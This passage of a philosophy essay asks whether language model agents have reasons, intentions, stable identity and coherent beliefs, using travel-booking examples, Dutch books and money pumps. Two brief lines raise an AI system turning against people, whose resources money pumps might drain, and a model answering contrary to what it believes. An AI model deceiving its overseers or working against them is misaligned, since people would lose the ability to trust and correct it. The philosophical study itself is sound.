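Korsgaard's case against machines would depend on the claim that an agent must recognise a response as appropriate and act *because* of that recognition. A classic BDI program has rules for selecting options but does not evaluate those rules. A language model agent might write that saving twenty euros is no reason to disrupt the hosts. If it kept the booking because of this judgement, and applied the same principle next month, it would have much of the structure that Korsgaard describes. It might have learned the principle from its training, but people also learn many of their principles from others.

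Some philosophers think that recognising a reason also takes phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it does not, because intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these have no particular feel. For example, someone may bring a passport to Zurich because they believe that Switzerland is a country, without any experience of believing it.

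Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer route that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, Aleks must identify the injury as morally relevant, treat it as counting against the short route, and be able to change course because of it. Semler argues that each ability concerns how an agent acquires and uses information, so none requires experience.

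Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people often do feel it, but that the feeling isn't necessary. If we learned that someone had made careful and flexible moral decisions without any feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

This seems right, but Korsgaard could accept it, because recognising that a response is appropriate may also have no particular feel. Semler's argument removes one reason for excluding machines, but it does not show that any current machine qualifies, and Semler does not claim that any does.

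### When a program draws the next word at random

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, focuses on how language models produce text. At each step, a model gives every possible next piece of text a score. The program turns these scores into probabilities and draws one piece at random:

probability of an option = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all options

T is the "temperature", which the operator sets. Suppose the travel software has narrowed the departure time to 18:00, with a score of 2, and 20:00, with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, it writes 18:00 about 88% of the time. At 0.5, this rises to about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

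Keshet is right that the random draw is not a choice. A person who decided by rolling a die would not become more of an agent if the die had more sides. But this shows only that randomness adds nothing to agency. The scores might still respond to reasons, such as the time the conference opens.

Sampling creates a problem for explaining individual actions. When the software writes 20:00 only because of an unlikely draw, its reasons for preferring 18:00 cannot explain why it wrote 20:00. One could say that it acts for a reason in most runs and makes a mistake in the others, which is tolerable when mistakes are rare and the agent corrects them.

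Keshet's argument therefore depends less on sampling than on the claim that models lack "intrinsic intentionality". A state has intrinsic intentionality if its meaning does not depend on anybody else's interpretation. When someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks a dog is there, the thought means something to the thinker. A thermometer reading of 22°C means something only to the people who use the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading, because training gives the model statistical patterns in language and no understanding of its own.

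But a goal that came from someone else need not depend on anyone's interpretation. Unlike a thermometer's display, which can't affect the temperature, the board state inside Othello-GPT affects its moves whether or not a researcher reads it. Dennett went further and argued that human intentionality is also derived, from natural selection. Keshet can answer that a causal role still doesn't make a state meaningful *for* the system, but then needs to explain what would, without assuming that only living or conscious things qualify.

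Keshet also requires agents to attribute actions to themselves and to treat them as commitments, and says that models generate outputs without any self-reference. Lindsey's "bread" test is evidence against a strong version of this claim, since a model's answer about whether it meant a word depended on its earlier activations. Commitment is harder to show. Keshet notes that a model may argue in one conversation that people should keep promises and in another that they may break them, without trying to reconcile the two. People do this too, but others can hold them to what they said before, whereas an agent with no record of the earlier conversation has nothing to reconcile.

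Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that current models already show weak reasons-responsiveness. This standard, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires an agent to have a mechanism that would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least some alternative situation. Sekatskaya points out that developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, so models have to find compromises. Someone who has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel faces the same kind of problem, because they cannot be perfectly honest and perfectly kind, and there is no fixed rule for balancing the two. Models also work out subgoals for complex requests.

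Sekatskaya's argument is a good reply to Keshet's claim that statistical processing leaves no room for responding to reasons, because a statistical process could also be one that responds to reasons. But weak reasons-responsiveness is a low standard. An agent could meet it even if it would refuse a fare of exactly 500 euros as too expensive but accept one of 501. Fischer and Ravizza themselves required more for moral responsibility: a more intelligible pattern of responses and a mechanism that is the agent's own. Sekatskaya's argument makes it plausible that models respond to some reasons, but it does not show that they respond reliably to the right ones or that they meet Keshet's demand for ownership.

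### Whether a model means anything by its words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If they are right, a model means nothing by its words, and an investigator cannot take its sentence "I chose this flight because the conference opens at nine" as a statement of its reason.

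Their examples support the first premise well. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, even though the same words would be true if she had meant the cricket bat. Her intention seems to settle what she said. But convention limits what she can intend. In Toronto, where "boot" means footwear, she can't expect "There is something in the boot" to convey that something is in the trunk of a car.

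One might reply that a model can borrow its meanings from the people who wrote its training data, as speakers sometimes borrow theirs from other speakers. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and her report means whatever the speaker meant. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such uses of ambiguous words are rare. When Sita makes the claim herself, it would be very odd for her not to mean one kind of bat or the other.

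The second premise is harder to defend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, so they cannot intend to refer to them. But many models now also train on images, and tools connect them to the systems they act on. An internal state might also play part of the role of Sita's intention. If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window and then advises the user to wear gloves and call an animal rescue service, something in it has favoured the animal reading of "bat". Interpretationists, realists and sceptics disagree about whether this state is an intention. Lederman and Mahowald accept a similar link between reference and intention but argue in the opposite direction, from a model's new names to the intentions behind them.

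Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument concerns what a speaker means by words. Even if they are right, a model might intend to book a flight without meaning anything by its explanation, just as a dog can intend to fetch a ball without meaning anything by a sentence. But this would make the model's intentions harder to find, because language model agents do much of their visible planning in sentences.

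Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, takes a position between the sceptics and those who treat models as ordinary speakers. He adopts Dennett's approach to be as generous to models as possible. In his example, ChatGPT gave Berdychiv, in Ukraine, as the place where Balzac was married. It then answered correctly when Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day and where an admirer should go to visit the site of the wedding. The easiest way to predict these answers is to attribute to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

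However, Frankish sees no basis for saying that a language model wants to inform anyone. People communicate because they have needs they cannot meet alone, and a language model has no needs. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by assuming only that it wants to play chess. A chatbot wants to play the "chat game", in which each move is a reply that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. It tells the user about Balzac because it wants to play and believes this to be a good move. On this account, the model acts for a reason, but only ever for this kind of reason. When it writes an apology, it is making a move in the game rather than apologising. Frankish calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

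Frankish's own example makes it doubtful that desires require needs. He attributes a desire to play to a chess computer, which has no needs, because doing so helps to predict its moves. By the same standard, an agent has a desire to get the professor to Vienna if attributing that desire predicts its behaviour better than attributing a general desire to chat. Frankish says that we attribute many desires to people because their words connect with so much else that they do. A language model agent also does more than converse when it searches for flights, pays for a seat and finds another after the airline cancels. Even if we described all this as a larger game of being a good assistant, we would still need to include the goal of getting the professor to Vienna to predict the agent's choices.

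Frankish also argues that people use sentences to make commitments. Someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that certain crackers contain it, concludes that she should not eat them and acts accordingly. He calls such commitments "superbeliefs" and thinks they depend on more basic abilities and needs that people share with other animals. Chatbots, he says, only shuffle sentences and do nothing further with the results. This is less true of agents, because a conclusion in their reasoning text can determine which booking they make. It is unclear whether an agent still treats that conclusion as binding once its situation or its instructions change.

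### Whether anything lasts long enough to be committed

A commitment needs an agent to keep it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, urge developers to stop treating language model agents as normal agents, because it is often unclear where one agent ends and another begins, or whether the same agent is still there later. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue through a task, persist from one session to the next, and be reasonably consistent. They think that if nothing meets these conditions, there is no stable agent to have goals or intentions.

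They trace the trouble to four features of language models. A model is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless a program puts them back into its input. It is stochastic, so the same request can produce different results. A small change in wording may produce a very different answer. Finally, everything reaches the model as units of text or similar codes, so a misleading description can change the situation it responds to.

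Suppose that on Monday the travel software promises the hosts in Vienna that the professor will be on the 18:00 flight. On Thursday, a new session starts without Monday's messages, so the model has no access to the promise. If a program supplies a summary that calls the flight "provisional", the model may cancel it. A second session with the same weights and a different plan might be running at the same time, and it would then be hard to say which session had made the promise and which was breaking it.

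These problems seriously threaten stability, but they affect some systems more than others. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, and a stored plan can carry Monday's decision into Thursday's session. Sekatskaya also finds some continuity within a single session, even in a model described as "stateless". Like Beckmann and Butlin, she identifies the agent with a "virtual instance" rather than with the hardware or the weights. As the model processes a conversation, its attention mechanism carries forward information from earlier text, which on her account includes beliefs and intentions. She accepts that a lasting agent would also need memory across sessions and a stable set of values.

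A program that adds the missing memory makes it less clear what the agent includes. Perrier and Bennett argue that the model remains stateless and that any persistence depends on how the program or user edits the history. Someone who altered Marta's diary could also make her miss an appointment, but she could check the diary against her own memory. An agent that has only the file could not detect the change unless something else in its records conflicted with it.

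One possible reply is to treat the whole system as the agent, including the program and its files. Perrier and Bennett observe that a corporation has no single body or mind and keeps its identity through stable institutions such as the law, so a company can keep a promise after everyone who made it has left. An AI travel agent might do the same if its operator gave it a fixed identity, protected its records and made every new session honour existing bookings. The promise would then bind the system, even if no single run of the model lasted long enough to keep it. A follower of Korsgaard would still ask whether the system had made the commitment its own or the operator was keeping it on the system's behalf.

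## Whether rationality requires coherence, and how much an agent needs

The views so far all give coherence some part in agency, but other philosophers doubt that anyone has a reason to be coherent. This dispute affects how we should interpret a machine's failure on a test. If the travel software seems to intend both the flight and the dinner, it might be an agent that has made a mistake, or it might have no intentions at all.

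### The poisoner who stops pumping

The requirement of means-end coherence can be read in two ways. Let R[…] mean "rationality requires that". On the narrow-scope reading, intending an end places the agent under a requirement to intend the means:

if I(E) & B(reaching E requires intending M now), then R[I(M)]

On the wide-scope reading, which Bratman accepts, the requirement covers the whole conditional:

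R[if I(E) & B(reaching E requires intending M now), then I(M)]

Anscombe's man at the pump intends to kill the people in the house and believes that he must keep pumping to do it. Suppose he no longer intends to pump but still intends the murder. He is irrational on both readings. On the narrow reading, rationality also requires him to intend to pump the poisoned water, because everything in the "if" clause is true of him. If people also have a reason to do what rationality requires, he has given himself a reason to poison a family just by deciding to, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

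On the wide reading, that conclusion does not follow. Rationality requires only that he not intend the murder while refusing to pump, and he can comply by giving up the murder. John Broome made this case for wide-scope requirements in "Normative Requirements" (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Stephen Darwall had argued similarly in 1983. In his example, a killer wants to use the most violent method and believes that is a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. The killer is irrational, but it does not follow that he has a reason to use a cleaver.

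Critics object that the wide reading treats two different ways of becoming coherent, intending the means and giving up the end, as equals. Suppose Marta notices that she doesn't intend to write for the passport number, and for that reason alone stops intending to keep the professor's seat. Her attitudes now fit together, but this is a strange way to reason. Dropping the flight because the professor was ill would be sensible. Defenders of the wide reading answer that separate rules govern which attitudes one may base on which others. Kolodny (2007) replies in *State or process requirements?* that some rules about how to reason are narrow, so bootstrapping would return if people had reasons to follow them. The wide reading still seems right about the poisoner, since a rule can forbid a combination of attitudes without settling the best way out of it.

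The choice of reading matters for testing machines. Suppose someone orders a program to do something harmful, and it stops after three of the five necessary steps. A test that checks only whether the program took the means would give it a lower score. On the wide reading, the program is incoherent only if it still intends the end, so the tester has to find out whether it does.

### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

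Even if the wide reading is correct, we can still ask why anyone should comply, as Niko Kolodny did in "Why Be Rational?" (2005). People usually decide what to believe by looking at the evidence, and what to do by considering what can be said for and against each option. They rarely count a belief's fit with their other beliefs in its favour. Kolodny thinks it would be fetishistic to aim at such fit for its own sake, and in "Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?" (2008) he calls it a myth that there are requirements of formal coherence as such.

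Kolodny has also explored another explanation of why incoherence looks bad. The evidence can't support both the belief that a flight leaves at 18:00 and the belief that it does not, so anyone who holds both must have gone against the evidence in at least one of them. On this explanation, the real mistake is going against the evidence, and incoherence is only a sign of it.

This works well for contradictory beliefs but less well for plans. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your reasons permit you either to go to the supermarket or to stay at home, and to go you must get on your bike now. Suppose you intend to go and know that you must cycle now, but don't intend to cycle. This combination is irrational, although no single attitude in it goes against your reasons. Benjamin Kiesewetter answers that people who keep intentions they won't carry out tend to waste resources,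 for example by writing shopping lists. That is often true, but the combination would seem just as incoherent if it wasted nothing.

Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) defends structural rationality as a genuine kind of rationality that can't be reduced to responding to reasons. One attraction of this view is that people can agree that someone is incoherent while disagreeing about much else. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that he should not hold both. For the same reason, a tester can find a machine's plans inconsistent without deciding whether its goals are worthwhile.

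In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes that a set of attitudes is incoherent when part of having those attitudes is being disposed to give up at least one of them under "full transparency", that is, when fully and consciously aware of having them all. If Marta were fully aware of her plans for the flight and the dinner and felt no pressure to change either, we would start to doubt that she intended both. His later book makes the more modest claim that we can recognise incoherence by this disposition.

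The proposal has trouble with weakness of will, in which people act against their own judgement of what they ought to do. A smoker may light a cigarette fully aware that she ought not to, and feel no inclination to change her mind or put the cigarette out. Worsnip seems to have to say either that nobody is ever in this state or that the smoker is not incoherent, and both are hard to believe.

Worsnip also argues that coherence can supply reasons of the right kind, unlike a bribe to believe something, but Kiesewetter and others dispute this. The supermarket example suggests, as Worsnip holds, that incoherence is a fault distinct from ignoring one's reasons, but it doesn't answer Kolodny's question about what is so bad about that fault.

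### A general and a dieter

If rationality consists in coherence, people should at least be able to be coherent. Heinzelmann (2024), in *Rationality is not coherence*, argues that this is sometimes impossible. She criticizes Broome's theory. One of its requirements, Enkrasia, is that people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, if they also believe that it is up to them. Another, Persistence of Intention, is a version of stability and requires an intention to last unless the agent reconsiders or some other mental event cancels it.

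In Greek legend, Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter to appease a goddess. He believes that, all things considered, he ought to do it and also ought to refrain. Enkrasia then requires him to intend to kill her and to intend not to, while another of Broome's requirements forbids contradictory intentions. The two beliefs are not contradictory, because "I ought to refrain" is a stronger claim than "It is not the case that I ought to do it." Broome's theory therefore has to count Agamemnon as irrational for believing that he is in a dilemma, and Heinzelmann reports that Broome accepts this. She thinks Agamemnon is responding sensibly to a real dilemma.

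Her other example is a dieter whose boss has invited them to a banquet. The dieter has to order two or three courses by lunchtime. They believe they ought to skip dessert, but they give in to temptation and order it. Changing the order would be a nuisance and might offend the boss, so they also believe they ought not to reconsider. Nothing relevant changes in the afternoon. At dinner, Enkrasia requires the dieter to intend to skip dessert and not to reconsider. Persistence requires them either to go on intending to have dessert or to reconsider. They can satisfy both requirements only by giving up one of these beliefs, and both beliefs may be well supported.

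The wide-scope reading is less helpful here because part of the requirement concerns the past. Someone who violates means-end coherence can either give up the end or stop refusing to take the means, but the dieter at dinner can't change what they intended at lunch.

Broome could reply that the dieter went wrong at lunch by ordering dessert against their own judgement. Heinzelmann answers that a theory of rationality should still be useful after a mistake. For example, someone who has made two conflicting promises does clearly better to break one and make amends than to break both out of spite. On Broome's theory, the dieter is irrational whether they politely decline the dessert or smear it in the host's face. Heinzelmann prefers the view that being rational means responding to available reasons, which lets the dieter weigh the harm to their health against the risk of offence.

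This is a good argument against the claim that coherence is the whole of rationality. It is weaker against Worsnip's view that coherence can show that something has to change and reasons can determine what should change. We also can't use the reasons view to work out what the dieter should do until we know how unhealthy the dessert is and how easily the boss takes offence.

Agamemnon's case also suggests that a fair test of a machine's coherence must allow at least one coherent response. If the professor orders the travel software to get him to Vienna on Thursday evening, and a dean with equal authority orders it to keep him in Madrid, a conflict in its plans may come from the orders. One coherent response would be to report the conflict and ask which order to follow.

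### Planning as self-government

Bratman answers Kolodny by connecting coherence with self-government. People govern themselves when their actions come from their own standpoint. A person who intends an end but refuses the means has no clear standpoint on that end, and so isn't governing herself with respect to it. If she has a reason to govern her own life, she therefore has a reason to make her plans coherent.

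*Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) explains how Bratman extends his account to self-government over time. A policy, in Bratman's sense, is an open-ended plan to do a certain thing in a certain kind of case. Some policies settle how much weight to give a consideration. A hiring committee might decide that an applicant's field will count for a great deal and the applicant's rank for nothing. Millgram calls such policies "a sort of cross-temporal spine of one's agency". Marta's principle that a small saving does not justify upsetting other people's arrangements could also be one. If she keeps it from one trip to the next, her decisions in June and in October will come from the same standpoint.

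The poisoner poses a problem for this account too. He can usually restore his self-government by abandoning the murder, so he need not have any reason to pump. But if he is too obsessed to abandon it, pumping is his only way of becoming coherent. Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent does not apply when a person cannot change the attitudes involved. Critics have challenged this reply. They also question whether everyone has a reason to govern themselves, since it is hard to see what would be good about a murderer governing himself well.

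Millgram raises a different worry, that people may not regard a policy they adopted for convenience as their own. Bratman's policies are supposed to settle questions that a person's judgements of value leave open, so people often adopt a policy partly because having one is convenient. At some universities, for example, the honour code obliges teachers to act as though students do not cheat. A teacher might follow it in everything she says and does while being sure that a particular student copied his essay. Her conduct would be consistent, but the policy wouldn't express what she thinks. Similarly, a machine might follow its operator's rule without exception and still not be governing itself by that rule.

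### What coherence might be needed for

Millgram notes that Bratman offers only a model of self-governing agency and that Bratman allows there may be others. Bratman's answer to Kolodny therefore doesn't imply that an incoherent being is not an agent. The claim that agents need coherence could mean that nothing incoherent is an agent, that incoherent agents are worse agents, or that nobody can make sense of an incoherent agent. Failing a coherence test would mean something different on each reading.

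Korsgaard comes closest to saying that coherence is necessary for being an agent at all. But she also holds that something is a requirement only if people can violate it. If only perfectly coherent beings were agents, no agent could violate the requirements of coherence. Marta would have stopped being an agent when she planned the flight and the dinner for the same evening, and become one again when she moved the dinner. At most, then, an agent needs some minimum of coherence.

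People fall short of perfect coherence all the time, sometimes for good reasons. Nobody can notice everything that follows from their beliefs. A careful author may also believe each claim in her book and yet admit in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. If it makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so she is right to expect at least one error, although her beliefs cannot all be true.

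Plans raise the same difficulty. If Marta has made fifty bookings for the year, each with an independent 98% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one will fail is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. She would be sensible to believe that at least one will fail. But if that belief is true, she cannot carry out all fifty, so she violates the requirement, as the formula states it, that her plans be consistent with her beliefs. She could fully meet the requirement only by being overconfident or by planning less.

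Weakness of will is a more serious failure, but it is still something agents do. A dieter who orders dessert because it looks delicious acts intentionally and for a reason. Some philosophers, going back to Plato's Socrates, have denied that anyone knowingly acts against their judgement of what is best. If they are right, we must have misdescribed either what the dieter believes or how free they are to resist. That would be surprising, given how common the experience is, but it would not show that the dieter is not an agent.

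A machine does not have to be perfectly coherent to be an agent, since no human is perfectly coherent. Testers could compare its coherence score with those of people doing the same tasks, but a low score would still be hard to interpret because nobody has established how much coherence an agent needs. This difficulty is smaller if, as Shea thinks, both coherence and agency come in degrees.

More plausibly, coherence makes someone a better agent. *Explaining the Virtue of Consistency* (2021) treats consistency as a virtue, a disposition to correct oneself so that one tends to act in line with the formal principle. On this view, a failed consistency test shows a flaw in an agent, and the tester should then check whether the agent corrects itself. Counting conflicts alone would rank an agent that creates two and repairs both below one that creates a single conflict and never notices it. But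 a good score on such a test does not show that a machine is an agent. A calendar program that rejects overlapping entries never double-books anyone, but few people would say that it intends to keep the appointments.

The claim that coherence makes agents interpretable comes from Dennett's side of the debate. Carl Mildenberger has used it to answer Kolodny by arguing that one reason to be rational is that other people can then make sense of us. This takes much less than perfect coherence. We understand the dieter very well by attributing attitudes that clash. They order dessert because they want it, then regret it because they believe they ought to skip it.

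So a failure can be evidence of agency if it has a pattern. Suppose the travel software double-books the professor only when the two requests come from different people. We could explain this by saying it intends to satisfy each person but fails to compare their requests. If it double-booked him at random, an interpretationist would attribute no such intentions to it, whereas a realist would want to look inside the software before deciding.

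### A life in several parts

How much coherence we find also depends on how long a period we examine. Millgram argues that human agency is segmented. It therefore fits neither side of the usual philosophical contrast between unified agents and fragmented ones, whose lives are in disarray. In what he calls serial hyperspecialisation, people devote themselves to one specialised way of life, with its own standards, and later move on to another. A trial lawyer might have a policy of exploiting every weakness in what people tell her. If she retrains as a hospice nurse, she should drop it. Her policies over forty years would contradict one another, though within each career they might fit together well.

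Millgram also thinks that the ideal of unity leaves people unable to deal properly with deep mistakes. If someone's policies settle what counts as a reason for her, and those policies are badly wrong, she can't use them to decide on better ones. If she stayed perfectly loyal to her earliest policies, she would be coherent but unable to correct her mistakes.

This is a good objection to demanding that an agent's policies agree over a whole lifetime. It doesn't excuse Marta's plans for Thursday, since the flight and the dinner belong to the same job and the same evening. We also can't excuse an inconsistency by declaring that a new segment has begun unless there is some independent sign of it, such as a change of career. A tester judging a machine's stability should likewise choose a period in which its task and instructions stay the same.

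### Pointing out the conflict

Worsnip's proposal suggests a way to test whether a particular failure shows irrational agency or no agency. The tester could show the travel software both of its plans for Thursday, with their times and places, and see what it does. If it drops or moves one of them, that is some evidence that it intended both and had not noticed the conflict. If it acknowledges the conflict but changes neither plan, it is doubtful that it intends both, although the smoker's case should make us hesitate.

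Software might pass this test without noticing the conflict. People tend to assume that something is wrong when somebody puts two of their plans side by side, and a machine might also change a plan just because a question about it usually means a mistake. The tester should therefore use the same wording to show the software two compatible plans, such as the Thursday flight and a Friday lunch in Vienna. If it changes those as well, its correction of the first pair is little evidence that it noticed a conflict.

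## Whether a system that predicts words can have coherent beliefs and preferences

An agent needs a settled view of when and where a flight and a dinner take place to tell that they conflict, and a fairly steady view of which matters more to choose sensibly between them. Coherent plans therefore depend on coherent beliefs and preferences. One reason to doubt that language models have either is that they learn to predict text written by millions of people who disagree with one another.

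### Which models ought to be coherent

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues think a language model that contradicts itself could be either, depending on how its developers trained it.

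One argument that such a system lacks beliefs is that beliefs are correct only if they are true. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. On this argument, a model trained only to predict text has no states that must be true to be correct, because its internal states only need to help it predict the next word. The model may form a picture of the world, but a false picture would be better for this purpose if it predicted the text more accurately. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, but the model learns from text that contradicts itself, so a model that learned the text faithfully could be expected to contradict itself too.

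Most models that people use have had further training. In a common method, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust its weights to make the kinds of answers that rate highly more likely. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard of correctness for the model's internal states. Those states can then be beliefs, and they ought to be coherent. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text selected for being true, might have the same effect.

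The argument assumes that a state's function comes from what training selected it for. That assumption is as disputable here as it was for the rhyme features. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. This is less of a problem when training rewards a program for passing its tests. The distinction is still useful because it means that contradictions in a model that has only learned to predict text are weak evidence of irrationality.

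### Reading a credence from the next word

Beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Language models assign probabilities to words, not to claims about the world, so Hofweber and colleagues propose a way of getting from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, such as "yes" and "sure". Do the same for all the ways it might disagree. Then

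credence in p = probability of agreeing ÷ (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

Suppose we ask the travel software's model whether it will rain in Vienna on Friday. The model gives 45% of its probability to agreeing, 30% to disagreeing and the rest to replies such as "I can't see the forecast". Its credence in rain is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6. We then ask in a new session whether Friday will be free of rain, and it gives 40% to agreeing and 40% to disagreeing, so its credence in no rain is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.1, which the definition deliberately allows. Rationality requires credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, but a believer can violate that requirement.

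Letting the model bet on these credences shows what is wrong with them. It would pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the model spends 1.10 to get back 1 and loses 0.10. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

An agent that never gambles might not care about this. Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on an argument of James Joyce's about accuracy. Score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the scores:

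penalty = (truth of "rain" − credence in rain)² + (truth of "no rain" − credence in no rain)²

If a system has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, its penalty, measured by squared error, is 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, reduce the penalty to 0.405 and 0.605, so they are closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the rules of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth whatever happens. Anything that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to avoid violating those rules.

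The probability that a model answers "yes" may not always measure belief. Hofweber and colleagues say this method fails for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), coherence lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way, but it is too weak on its own to identify beliefs. For example, the claims a lawyer accepts only for the purposes of a trial can be coherent even if the lawyer doesn't believe them.

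### Why the likeliest answers may not fit together

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor is bound to be exploitable even if its word probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they follow from a consistent assignment of probabilities to claims. Such a model would give "yes" in answer to "Is A true?" the same probability as "no" in answer to "Is A false?", so the problem with the rain could not arise. His argument concerns the next step, in which a program turns the probabilities into an answer.

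Suppose we ask the model, in separate sessions, how likely it is that the professor's flight will leave late, that the airline will cancel it, and that one or the other will happen. The model divides its probability among three views, using the numbers from Goldstein's example:

| View | Model's probability for the view | Late | Cancelled | Late or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
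| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, because a flight can't be both late and cancelled, and the view's figures for those two outcomes add up to its figure for "late or cancelled". If the program always picks the most probable answer, the model will give view 1's figures of 30% for lateness and 40% for cancellation. But it will give 30% for "late or cancelled" instead of the 70% that coherence requires, because views 2 and 3 agree on 30% and together have a probability of 0.6.

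Suppose the system trades bets that each pay $100. It pays $30 for a bet that the flight will be late and $40 for a bet that it will be cancelled, then sells a bet on "late or cancelled" for $30, leaving it $40 down. If the flight is late or cancelled, the system collects $100 and pays out $100. If the flight leaves on time, no bet pays, so the system loses $40 in every case.

A person who was unsure which view was right could avoid this by averaging them. That would give 21% for lateness, 25% for cancellation and 46% for either, which are coherent. Goldstein thinks next-word prediction can instead only do something like picking the most likely answer to each question. Drawing answers at random, as most chatbots do, makes the problem worse, because the model may then give different answers to the same question.

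Preferences have the same problem. Suppose the model divides its probability among four rankings of three hotels:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Station, Park, Palace | 0.4 |
| Park, Palace, Station | 0.2 |
| Palace, Station, Park | 0.2 |
| Palace, Park, Station | 0.2 |

When we offer the software two hotels at a time, it picks the Station over the Park, the Park over the Palace and the Palace over the Station, each with a probability of 0.6. Each ranking is consistent, but the choices go in a circle. If the software has a room at the Palace and will pay 5 euros for any hotel it prefers, we can use it as a money pump by selling it the Park, then the Station, then the Palace again, which leaves it with the room it started with and 15 euros poorer.

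### Whether the argument reaches a whole agent

These examples work only if the model answers each question in a fresh session. Goldstein accepts that a model can keep its answers consistent within one conversation, because its earlier answers are part of its input. If it has already answered 30% and 40%, it can use those numbers to work out that the third answer must be 70%. Each conversation might then be a separate agent, as in his work with Levinstein, and be coherent even if the underlying model is not.

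A language model agent also works from a record of its words and actions, and a stored file can carry that record into later sessions. The agent can calculate the average of its estimates or look up what it has already bought. This doesn't guarantee coherence, because the model has to use the record properly. But it does mean that a proof about isolated answers does not automatically apply to the whole system. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from an AI system that had turned against them. But an agent that checked its past trades could stop paying after one round.

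The argument also requires the model to spread its probability over several answers. If it averaged internally and gave nearly all its probability to "21%", there would be no clash. Goldstein replies that training penalises such certainty, because the text that models learn from contains many different claims about likelihoods. This is plausible for a model that has learned only from text, but less so after further training, which can reward one right answer. A good model asked for 17 × 23 gives almost all its probability to 391, however many wrong answers people have posted online. Researchers would have to measure whether models treat questions about likelihoods and preferences the same way as arithmetic, so the "never" in Goldstein's title seems too strong.

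Goldstein argues that even coherent states inside a language model would not function as beliefs. A belief combines with a desire to produce action by making one option look more valuable than another, whereas a language model's probabilities produce words directly. He concedes that a network could in principle contain beliefs and desires that jointly control its word probabilities, but he thinks its answers would still be incoherent.

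Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that language models fall short of ideal rationality, as people do. Goldstein accepts that agents can have beliefs and desires despite local lapses. He thinks models are worse off than people because human lapses look like noise or particular biases around a mostly rational pattern, while a model's outputs are better explained by its following its word probabilities. But knowing that a model gave the most likely answer doesn't tell us which answer was most likely, so we may still need to attribute beliefs and desires to predict it. How well that works depends on how common the lapses are, and Goldstein calls for a benchmark to measure them.

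### How models respond to evidence

Bayes' theorem says how credences should change with new evidence. In one form,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first claim is true ÷ its probability if the second is true)

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models update their beliefs as the theorem requires. In one example, "My favourite author is" can be completed with "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen". The researchers measured how much the model's odds between the two names changed when they added "I prefer reading social observers." They compared this with the change required by the theorem, which they calculated from the probability the same model assigned to that sentence for a reader who favours Shakespeare and for one who favours Austen. They made 6,460 such comparisons for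 models from five families and calculated the correlation between the actual and required changes.

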